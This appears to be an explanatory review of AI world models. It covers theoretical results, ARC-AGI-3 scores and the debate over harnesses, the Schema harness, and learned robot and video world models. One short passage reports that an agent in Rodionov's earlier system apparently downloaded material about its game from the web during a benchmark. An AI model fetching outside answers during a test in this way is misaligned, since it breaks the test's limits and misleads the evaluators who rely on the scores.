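A goal is either a list of subgoals to reach in order, such as getting to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest list. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. For example, if the best possible agent would reach a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must reach it at least 72 percent of the time.

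The theorem states that for any such agent, with *n* greater than 1, the agent's choices alone determine an estimate P̂ of every one of these probabilities, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The full set of estimates is a world model, since it predicts the next state from the present state and an action. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when *n* is 11 and at most 0.07 when *n* is 101. Long goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 might succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but the error would still be at most 0.07 if this value of δ held for goals of depth up to 901.

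### Reading the model off the agent's choices

The proof uses only the agent's first move on each of a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup with probability P, and someone who can't see the gripper wants to know P. They tell the robot either to press the red button and then pick up the cup at most *k* times in ten attempts, or to press the blue button and then pick it up more than *k* times. The robot can't switch options after pressing a button, so its best choice is the button whose result is more likely.

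If P is 0.7, the chance of more than six successes is 65 percent, so a perfect robot presses blue when *k* is 6. The chance of more than seven is only 38 percent, so it presses red when *k* is 7. An observer who raises *k* from 0 to 10 will see the robot change buttons at 7 and can estimate P as 7/10.

An imperfect robot may change too early or too late. But whenever it picks the less likely side, that side must be at least 1 − δ times as likely as the other, or the robot would exceed its permitted failure rate. This keeps the change close to the middle of the range of likely results. For N attempts, a standard inequality (Chebyshev's) then gives

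|k/N − P| ≤ √[ P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ)) ]

The N attempts take two subgoals each, one for getting into position and one for the result, and pressing the button adds one more, so the depth *n* is 2N + 1. Replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem. When δ is 0, this bound equals the standard deviation of the success rate in N real attempts, so questioning a perfect robot is about as informative as watching it try N times.

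### The limits of the theorem

A capable agent could behave as if a rare event never happened and still meet the theorem's conditions. If P is one in a thousand, with δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the permitted error is about 0.005, nearly five times P. Ignoring the event may be harmless if it is minor, such as a dropped cup, but not if it is serious, such as a fire.

An agent also doesn't need a model if it pursues only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that even a perfect agent of this kind may give no information about how large the probabilities are. To reach a state in one step, the agent only has to pick the action most likely to work. The same action could be best whether its chance of success is 90 percent and the alternative's is 80, or its chance is 20 percent and the alternative's is 10.

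The agent does not need to do well on every goal, because the proof uses only a small set of either-or goals. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, but the models recovered from their choices were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two other restrictions, extending the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to worlds that the agent can see only in part. The second extension is weaker than it sounds, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent can therefore reach a goal without knowing it, and can do as well as possible by wandering at random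 after its first move. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

### Adapting when the world changes

A world model in this sense predicts what the agent's own actions will do, but it can leave out how other things affect one another. For example, if pressing a button always produces a flash and a bang at the same moment, a robot can predict both perfectly without knowing whether the flash sets off the bang. But if somebody removes the bulb, the robot won't know whether pressing the button will still produce a bang.

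Richens and Everitt (2024) prove two earlier theorems about changes of this kind in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They consider an agent that makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, which doesn't affect the facts it is about. Somebody changes the situation by interfering with one or more variables and tells the agent what has changed. The first theorem states that if the agent's decisions are optimal after every such change, and after every random mixture of such changes, they determine the full causal model of everything that affects how good the outcome is, including variables the agent never observes. The theorem holds for almost all tasks in which the best decision depends on the state of the world, and the exceptions are finely balanced.

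The proof resembles the one with the buttons. It varies the mixture of changes until the best decision switches, and derives the causal model from the points where this happens. The second theorem covers imperfect agents. If an agent's decisions always come within a small amount of the best achievable value, those decisions determine an approximate causal model. The model's errors grow in proportion to that amount, and it may omit weak causal links.

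Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She can't try random decisions on them to see what happens. To keep making good decisions there, and in every other ward that might differ in a similar way, she must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. A medical AI that adapted as well as she does would need the same knowledge. In their example, the doctor's decision doesn't affect the environment, which is rarely true of treating patients. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment.

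Together with the hospital example, this implies that if records fit two causal explanations, no method of training on those records alone can guarantee good decisions after every change. Such decisions would reveal which explanation is true, and the records can't determine that.

These theorems do not show that today's AI systems have accurate models of the real world. They apply to agents that are reliable across a wide range of goals or changes, and neither paper shows that any present system is that reliable outside a small simulation. A real workplace has no fixed list of states, changes over time, and hides much of what matters. The model is also only implicit in the agent's choices, and Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses it to plan.

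The results can equally support pessimism, since an agent can't be reliable over long tasks if it has no way to learn how its world works. They also start with an agent that already performs well, so they don't show how much trial and error an agent would need to perform that well in an unfamiliar environment.

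## Can a system work out the rules and the goal of an environment it has never seen?

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to try actions to learn what they do, and each attempt may take time or do damage. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games for testing AI, measures how many actions an agent needs to learn a game and win it. The games come with no instructions and no on-screen explanation of what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, released the games in March 2026 and described them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

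Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. A game has at least six levels and awards no points along the way, so the only clear sign of success is the end of a level.

The designers tried to keep out anything a player might know from elsewhere. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and bump into each other. The designers also compared the games in pairs, and considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions put together.

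A player can discover the goal because the first level is easy enough to win by luck. In a game called LS20, random key presses win the first level about once in 355 tries. That win is an example of what the game rewards, and later levels build on it with new mechanics. Random play rarely wins those levels, because the designers rejected any that it could win more than once in 10,000 tries.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished the first time they played. It published 25 games and kept 110 secret, in two sets of 55. The secret games are harder, and the designers deliberately made them unlike the public ones.

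### Scoring by the number of moves

An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it took (*a*) compared with a typical person playing for the first time (*h*):

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

*h* is the median number of actions taken by the testers who completed the level. If *h* is 10, an agent that needs 20 actions scores 25 percent and one that needs 100 scores 1 percent. Squaring the ratio lowers the scores of agents that try everything until something works. Only actions in the game count, so thinking longer doesn't reduce the score. An agent that needs fewer than *h* actions can score slightly above 100 percent on a level, but its score for the whole game is capped at 100 percent.

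The second level of a game counts twice as much as the first, the third counts three times as much, and so on. In a game with six levels, an agent that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29 percent. An agent that finishes all six but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 percent. A score of 60 percent therefore doesn't mean that the agent solved 60 percent of the games.

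### From half a percent to 100 percent

The best official score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51 percent in March 2026 to 7.78 percent in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent by August, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026).

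On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for OpenAI's next model, because the foundation had tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a procedure for its work. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December, which make up the last three rows here:

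| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The foundation also ran an open competition, in which systems had to work without internet access on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent, though nobody claimed the grand prize of $700,000. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran a compressed open model on a single graphics processor for nine hours. The agent tested its guesses with short bursts of actions. It saved confirmed rules,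 useful scripts and rejected guesses in files, so it still had them after its earlier conversation was gone. High scores therefore no longer require a leading company's private model.

### Writing a game's rules as a program

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of how a system can learn one of these games. It describes a harness in which a language model writes the rules of the game as a program and corrects the program as it plays.

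In LS20, for example, the player has to discover that it is carrying a symbol around a map and must make the symbol match a target. It also has to discover that some things on the map rotate the symbol and others change its colour, that energy is limited, and that each refuelling station works only once.

The model begins by exploring and then writes a program, P. One part of P turns the coloured grid into objects and properties, such as the position of the player and the colour of the symbol. The other part contains rules for what each action does. Together they make a prediction:

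(next screen, new memory) = P(memory, present screen, action)

The memory holds anything from earlier moves that still matters. P is a world model that the harness can run and check.

The harness then replays every recorded move through the program and lists the wrong predictions. The model uses the list to correct its rules and runs the check again. The check prevents the model from fixing a rule for the current level while breaking one that earlier levels depended on. In a game called AR25, a version of the agent without the check changed how the program identified the active piece, which improved predictions on the current level but cut agreement with the whole history from 97.7 to 65.2 percent.

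Once the program fits the history well enough, the model can use it to plan. The model sets a target, such as reaching the goal with a matching symbol, and a search procedure tries sequences of moves in the program until one reaches the target. These simulated moves don't count towards the score. The target can also be an experiment, such as reaching an object to find out what it does.

Finally, the harness carries out the plan in the real game, one move at a time, and compares each screen with the prediction. On the third level of LS20, the program had no rule for the object that changes colours, so it predicted that the symbol would stay orange, but the symbol turned blue. When a prediction is wrong, the harness cancels the remaining moves and shows the model what happened, so the model can add the missing rule, check it against the history and plan again.

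The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and what it learns about the game goes into the program. This partly answers Sutton's complaint that language models don't adjust when something unexpected happens.

### How much each step helps

With Claude Fable 5, Schema finished all 25 public games and scored 99.2 percent, using 57 percent as many actions as the human baseline. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the same model could also keep notes and run programs but scored 58.7 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.3 percent in OpenAI's coding tool and 96.7 percent in Schema.

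Zeng and colleagues removed one part of the harness at a time and tested what remained on the ten games that took people the most actions, using the weaker Claude Opus 4.8:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| No replay check against the history | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stopping at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

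In the game LS20, an agent without the last step assumed on the second level that it could use refuelling stations repeatedly. It kept going for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. An accurate world model isn't enough for acting well, even in a small game. On the fifth level, an agent without the search had a program that correctly reproduced all 252 recorded moves, but it worked out its routes by hand, and did so badly. It took 233 actions to finish, compared with 65 for the full system.

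All these scores come from the public games, which the foundation does not count as evidence of progress because people who build a harness can study them first. An agent may also find answers online. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an earlier system similar to Schema. One agent in an older version of that system had apparently downloaded material about its game from the web, so Rodionov discarded the old results and hid the games' names from later agents.

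Schema was also tested on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, where a wrong answer can lose the player a life. With GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort, Schema won 19 of the 21 public games and lost 34 lives, while a basic harness won 11 and lost 96. When the model could reason for as long as possible, Schema won 21 games and the basic harness won 19. Schema seems to replace some of the reasoning that a model could otherwise do itself, at least in short games.

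### Rules that models write without being asked

Schema requires the model to write a program, but recent models often write one without being asked. The developer Jeremy Berman gave Claude Opus 5 a plain coding environment, a command for making moves and a log of what had happened. 新智元 reports that he didn't ask it to build anything. The model finished 24 of the 25 public games and scored 96.2 percent. It wrote 269 programs, including code for reading the screen in every game and search functions in 23. It wrote working simulators in only nine, so most games evidently didn't need a complete one.

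ARC Prize found something similar in GPT-6 Astra's notes. The model described game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning moves. In its notes for one game, it recorded the direction a hub faced and the length of each moving part, and matched each operation to the controls that performed it. Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 percent of levels. The people tested were members of the public playing the game for the first time, so the result doesn't show how Astra compares with skilled players.

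These notes are easier to interpret than the probes researchers used on Othello models, because anyone can read a rule and check whether it is true of the game. But they may be incomplete. The adapter stores the model's reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read, so Astra may have relied on other rules or guesses that never appeared in its notes.

### Did the model or the harness earn the score?

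GPT-6 Astra's two scores led to an argument about what ARC Prize had measured. OpenAI had already given its view in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games, and it blamed two features of the official harness.

IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) describes two changes OpenAI made to the harness that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The original harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some short notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, which could include the model's first discoveries. OpenAI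 kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games then rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

The foundation kept its harness sparse because it wanted to compare all companies' models under the same conditions and worried that scores from a clever harness would reflect the skill of its designers. In an early test, a harness built by outside researchers raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at 0 on another.

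Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, but 62.7 percent in the Standard harness at maximum effort. She also objects to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, because only Astra had the adapter. With the Standard harness for both, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent.

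But her headline goes too far. ARC Prize says the adapter contains no hints about the games. It lets the model keep what it has worked out, as a person playing the game would. When OpenAI gave Sol the same kind of memory, Sol still scored only 38.3 percent on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9 percent on secret ones. Astra, the newer model, was therefore much better with either kind of memory, and the adapter removed a handicap that had hidden part of its ability.

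NVIDIA (2026) also credited system design when its agent system AVO reached 100 percent with Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30 percent by itself. But the same model had already scored 96.2 percent on the public games in Berman's bare environment, so elaborate engineering may not have added much. The foundation's designers expected the most general ideas from harnesses to become part of the companies' own products. If that happens, it will be harder to separate the model from the harness.

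### New games, but small worlds

These results show that an AI system can work out unfamiliar rules and an unstated goal in fewer actions than most beginners need. How far this ability carries over to other environments depends on what made the games learnable.

The games come with no recorded examples to learn from, but they give quick feedback and have a simple measure of success, so an agent can produce its own examples. Rodionov argues that the games suit this approach because they are simple enough to write down as a program, while wasted actions matter enough that blind trial and error does badly.

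They also leave out much of what makes acting in the world difficult. Nothing moves while the player thinks, so an agent doesn't have to forecast changes it doesn't cause. The agent has to discover a goal, but the designer has fixed it and the game confirms it, so the agent never has to weigh what different people want. Mistakes only waste actions and sometimes force a restart. ARC-AGI-3 therefore mainly tests whether an agent can predict the effects of its own actions.

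The secret games may also have been more familiar to the models than to the human testers. Keeping games secret stops a model from memorising them, but a company could still train it on thousands of generated games in the same style. The foundation's designers suspect that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention the test or the code. A score alone can't show whether a model has had this kind of practice.

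The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls Astra's notes "extraordinarily vindicating". But he also says that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he suspects that Astra will have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He wrote this the day Astra was released and called it very tentative. How well agents do real work is a better test of his prediction than any game.

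Some evidence already suggests that the ability is uneven. GPT-6 Astra failed more often than not in the simulated greenhouses and data centres that Chen and colleagues built, although those systems were also artificial and followed fixed rules. But it could run far fewer experiments there than in ARC-AGI-3, where a player can make hundreds of moves and see the whole screen after each one.

A bigger world is harder too, even if its rules are just as strict. MazeBench has 256 connected rooms and 100 gems to collect. In 36 hours, GPT-6 Astra in Schema collected 33 gems and visited 139 rooms, slightly more than the median of the 50 best human players. It learned early on that the player slides on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it used that rule to plan a 38-move route through an ice maze it had just entered, and every move went as predicted. That is a very long time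 for a language model to retain knowledge, but the agent still left two thirds of the gems uncollected.

Schema can treat a single wrong prediction as proof that a rule is wrong or missing, because the same move in the same state of a game always has the same result. But a cup pushed across a table never slides quite the same way twice. An agent that rewrote its rules after every small error would make no progress with the cup, so it would also have to learn which errors matter.

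## Can learned models predict the results of physical actions?

A robot can't predict exactly how far a push will move a cup. Researchers therefore train neural networks on recordings to predict the approximate result of an action, and they have the robot look again before it plans its next move.

### Trying out actions inside a model

A learned world model usually has two parts. An encoder, f, turns the camera image x into a list of numbers z, the internal state, which might record where the cup and the gripper are. A predictor, g, takes the internal state and a possible action a, and gives the next internal state and the reward r. With hats marking predictions:

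zₜ = f(xₜ)

(ẑₜ₊₁, r̂ₜ₊₁) = g(zₜ, aₜ)

Feeding the predicted state back into g with a second action gives a prediction two steps ahead, and so on. The system can therefore try out a sequence of h actions without moving. It scores each sequence by adding up the predicted rewards and an estimate, V, of the reward still to come after the last step:

score = r̂ₜ₊₁ + r̂ₜ₊₂ + … + r̂ₜ₊ₕ + V(ẑₜ₊ₕ)

It then carries out the first action of the best sequence, looks at the result and plans again.

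Suppose a robot has to move a cup 10 cm. Its model predicts that a gentle push will move the cup 6 cm, a firmer push will move it 9 cm, and a hard push will knock it over. The robot chooses the firmer push, but the cup moves only 8 cm. The robot then plans its next push from the position its camera shows, so the 1 cm error doesn't carry over. Training on the recorded error could also improve the model, but the robot can use a new camera image to correct its plan even if the model never changes.

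DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, used a loop of this kind to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games with a learned model in place of the rules. To choose a move, it predicted only the reward, the value of the position and the most promising moves, not what the board or screen would look like.

The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, use a world model mainly for practice. Each agent trains its policy, the rule that picks an action from what the agent observes, on sequences that the model generates. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the fourth version, which learned to play Minecraft from recordings alone. According to the updated overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the recordings contain 2,500 hours of people playing.

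Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the next frames of a Minecraft recording from the player's mouse and keyboard actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards. Finally, it trained its policy by reinforcement learning inside the model, which supplied both the results of actions and the rewards. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it without playing the real game during training.

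This matters for robots, because a half-trained robot can break things while it practises. The world model also learned mostly from video with no record of the player's actions, and needed only a small amount of video that included them. But Minecraft is a single game with fixed rules, and thousands of hours of recordings cover it well, which is more data than exists for most household robot jobs.

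### How small errors add up

If a model is right with probability p at each step, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets through n steps without an error is pⁿ. For a model that is right 99 percent of the time, the chance of 100 correct steps in a row is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A model that is right 99.9 percent of the time at each step has about a 90 percent chance of making no error over 100 steps. Over 20,000 steps, even a model that is right 99.99 percent of the time has only a 14 percent chance of making no error.

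One wrong prediction makes another more likely, because the model has to continue from a state that may look unlike anything in its training data. Searching for the best plan can also make things worse. If a planner tests 1,000 sequences of actions and the model wrongly predicts great success for ten of them, the planner will probably choose one of those ten. But many errors are too small to matter, and a robot that looks again after every action needs good predictions only as far ahead as it plans. Dreamer 4 also never generates all 20,000 steps in one go. It generates a short sequence and estimates the value of everything after it.

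Training can reduce the problem too. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. For part of the training, each model had to continue from its own predictions so that it would learn to cope with its errors. At first it did this for only two steps at a time. With this two-step training, larger models were no more reliable than smaller ones when simulated robots had to reach around a kitchen appliance, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion.

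The researchers then lengthened these runs to ten steps in the last phase of training, and added sharper images. Performance now rose steadily with the amount of computing used in training, although models under 300 million parameters still tended to get stuck behind the appliance. Because the images changed at the same time, the longer runs may not account for all of the improvement.

Some physical skills needed far more training than others. Models could move the gripper to a target after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, but none could push an object towards a target until about 10²², a hundred times as many. To push something, a model has to predict how both the arm and the object will move.

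### Predicting pixels or predicting features

Researchers disagree about what a world model should predict. One approach is to generate the future as video. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that Google DeepMind's Genie learns to do this from recordings that don't include the actions. Genie infers hidden actions that account for the changes between frames, and a user can choose among them to explore a generated scene. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 handles text, images, video, sound and robot actions in one model. *Cosmos 3* (2026) proposes using it as a source of training data, a starting point for specialised robot models, and a simulator where robots can practise.

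Models that generate video can train on almost any video, nobody has to decide in advance which details matter, and a person can watch a prediction and see what is wrong with it. But generating video takes a lot of computing, much of it for details that don't affect the decision, such as reflections on the table. Hafner and colleagues note that models such as Genie 3 still struggle with the exact physics of objects in contact, and often need many graphics processors to run one scene in real time.

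Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed in 2022 that a world model should predict abstract features of the future instead. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, an encoder turns both the present frame and a later one into features, and a predictor learns to predict the later features from the present ones. If a tree is visible through the window behind the cup, the encoder can ignore its leaves, which nobody could predict. *VJEPA* (2026) summarises the wider proposal, in which an agent would plan with predictions at several levels of detail and over several timescales. *H-JEPA* (2026) builds a version of this with a stack of world models.

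When a model predicts features, its encoder could give every frame the same ones, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) calls preventing this collapse a central design issue. Most of these models also make only one prediction. A cup on the edge of a table might fall or stay, and a prediction partway between the two would match neither outcome. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), VJEPA predicts a range of outcomes instead, but so far only in theory and toy experiments.

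Meta's V-JEPA 2 first learned features from more than a million hours of internet video. Meta then trained a predictor on 62 hours of robot recordings. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that the model could plan how to grasp and move objects in new environments when given pictures of intermediate goals. The paper also reports that planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a method that generated pixels.

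RoboJEPA builds on this work and needs only one picture, of the final result. Its planner generates many sequences of actions at random, keeps those whose predicted final features are closest to the features of the picture, tries variations on them, and repeats. Zholus and colleagues tested it on a real robot arm alongside π0-FAST and π0.5, two vision-language-action models from the company Physical Intelligence. These models predict the robot's next movements from camera images and a written instruction, without predicting their results.

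| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |

The comparison is unfair because RoboJEPA was given its goal as a picture, while the text-driven models were given theirs as a sentence. The text-driven models may have failed at lifting mainly because the word "lift" is rare in the robot data used to fine-tune them, which consists mostly of picking things up and putting them down. Unusual wording couldn't affect RoboJEPA, but it failed in nearly three quarters of its attempts to pick something up and place it.

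A larger model might not help much by itself. Zholus and colleagues found that the prediction error, L, depended on the amount of computing, C, as follows:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

E is the error that would remain even with unlimited computing, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters accurately predicted the errors of the two larger models, and showed that the largest models' errors were already close to E. Training on longer runs lowered E itself, so better training may reduce error more than increasing model size.

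Generated pictures can help robots too. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model from Physical Intelligence that can receive pictures, generated by a separate image model, of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. The robot data included moving food from a fridge to a microwave but never the reverse, and the generated pictures were critical when the researchers asked the robot to do the reverse. The image model had learned from far more varied material on the web, so it could generate a picture of a goal that appeared in no robot recording. Predicting features currently looks better for comparing many possible actions quickly, while predicting pictures looks better for drawing on material from the web.

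### Physics outside the training range

A world model is most useful when it can predict something nobody has recorded. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether video models can do this. They used simulated videos of simple shapes so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. They separated the tests into familiar cases, new combinations of familiar things, and values beyond the training range.

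In the simplest test, a ball rolled at constant speed. Each model was given the first three frames of a video and generated the rest. For speeds and sizes within the training range, the largest model's average error in speed was 0.012, barely above the 0.010 error from the measuring method itself. Outside that range, its error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data didn't reliably help. A medium-sized model's error outside the range was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

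The models seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a rule. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model sometimes made a slow ball reverse. Another model, trained only on red balls and blue squares, turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests. The models did better with values that fell in a narrow gap between training examples.

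Models did much better on new combinations of objects. Kang and colleagues made scenes from eight types of object, four at a time, which gives 70 combinations, and kept ten for testing. People judged 67 percent of the test videos physically implausible when the model had trained on six combinations, and 10 percent when it had trained on 60. The second model also trained on ten times as many videos, but Kang and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quantity.

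These were small models trained from scratch, and today's video models have seen vastly more. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, tested eight of them on 40 physical situations. They measured the objects in the generated videos and checked whether the measurements fitted the laws of physics. For a ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed v, for example, the maximum height is v²/4g and the distance to landing is v²/g, so

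height / distance = 1/4

This holds whatever the speed and the strength of gravity, so the researchers could measure both lengths in pixels.

The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100, and Cosmos 3 Super scored 42.46. All eight models scored above 93 for water finding the same level in connected vessels. For a dropped ball, they averaged 26.61, even though up to 15 points came from visual consistency alone and every one of these videos passed that check. Falling objects must be common in the training videos, so the models are unlikely to have failed because they had seen too few examples. They probably learned what a fall looks like without learning how quickly a falling object speeds up.

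All eight models scored zero for physics on videos of a floating block of ice melting with a stone inside. The water level should drop, because the stone displaces less water on the bottom than it did while the ice held it up. Some low scores in the test aren't evidence of wrong physics, because the required event never happened properly in the video. The measurements seem sound in simple cases, since animations computed from the correct laws scored 97.53 on average.

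In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) tested four video models on videos of real accidents, such as a child stumbling while running. They cut each video at the moment the accident became unavoidable and asked the models to continue it. People judged that the continuation showed the real event in only 6.8 to 14.0 percent of cases. The continuations tended to return to ordinary activity, so the child might keep running.

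The researchers then added a written warning from another AI system, whose only input was the same opening clip. With the warning, Alibaba's Wan 2.7 matched the real event in 62.2 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 46.3 to 77.8), while the other three models reached only 9.3 to 19.4 percent. Wan 2.7 could evidently generate many of these accidents but rarely did so without the warning. This is a serious weakness for a robot, because a world model that predicts things will go on as usual will miss the accidents the robot most needs to avoid.

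### Familiar tasks in new homes

*π0.5* (2025) reports tests of robots in three real homes that were absent from the training data. The robots put items in drawers, laundry in a basket and dishes in the sink. They succeeded consistently despite the new layouts and objects, though they had trained on this kind of cleaning elsewhere.

Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 harder instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had never seen. Each of the 14 scenarios had three to six instructions for tasks such as tidying objects, opening furniture and wiping up spills. π0.7 followed most of the instructions and did much better than the company's two previous models.

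New places are still difficult, though. *LocoManiLab* (2026) tested twelve policies for humanoid robots, which have to move around as well as handle objects, and found that they still had limited ability to work in unfamiliar scenes. Success rates can also hide problems. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) found that leading models made many mistakes in simulated homes that don't appear in the usual test results.

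### New tasks

Robots succeed less often on new tasks. Ai and colleagues report that robots controlled by π0.7 often succeed more than 90 percent of the time on tasks from its training, and 60 to 80 percent of the time on new tasks or tasks new to a particular robot. They could scoop rice into a cooker, spin a desk fan and wipe a pair of headphones, although nobody had collected robot data for these tasks.

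It also folded T-shirts with a large two-armed robot, and succeeded 80 percent of the time, although its training data had no examples of that robot handling laundry. Ten experienced operators, who had never folded shirts with that robot either, succeeded 80.6 percent of the time by remote control. The model had learned to fold on smaller robots, and it changed the angle of its grip to suit the bigger arms.

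The drops were much larger in other tests. In *LocoManiLab*, the policy that did best on new tasks, XR-1, succeeded in 80.2 percent of trials on familiar tasks but only 25.2 percent on new ones. Each familiar task had 20 trials and each new one had 10, so a single trial could change a new task's success rate by ten percentage points. That can't explain the drop, which was large for all twelve policies.

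*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5 five times on a set of new tasks and found an average success rate of 24 percent, with little variation between runs. The model sometimes succeeded at turning off a light and closing a microwave, but failed at other tasks, such as closing a laptop and putting an umbrella in a stand. On familiar tasks, it took meat off a grill every time but never fit an object onto a square peg.

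These results may differ from π0.7's partly because the tasks weren't equally new. Ai and colleagues admit that they can't be sure which tasks were unseen, because their training data is so large and varied that it may contain related skills. That variety seems to help. When they removed the most varied fifth of the robot data, the model did much worse on new tasks than when they removed a random fifth. Similarly, Kang and colleagues found with simulated objects that a model handles new combinations better when it has trained on more combinations.

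Even π0.7 couldn't do long new tasks from a single request. For example, cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer takes several stages and up to five minutes, and the robot needed a person to coach it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used records of this coaching to train a second model to give the instructions. On five new tasks, the robot did about as well with this model as with a live coach. Nobody had to demonstrate new movements, but a person still had to work out the steps first.

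## Can AI agents achieve goals in open-ended work?

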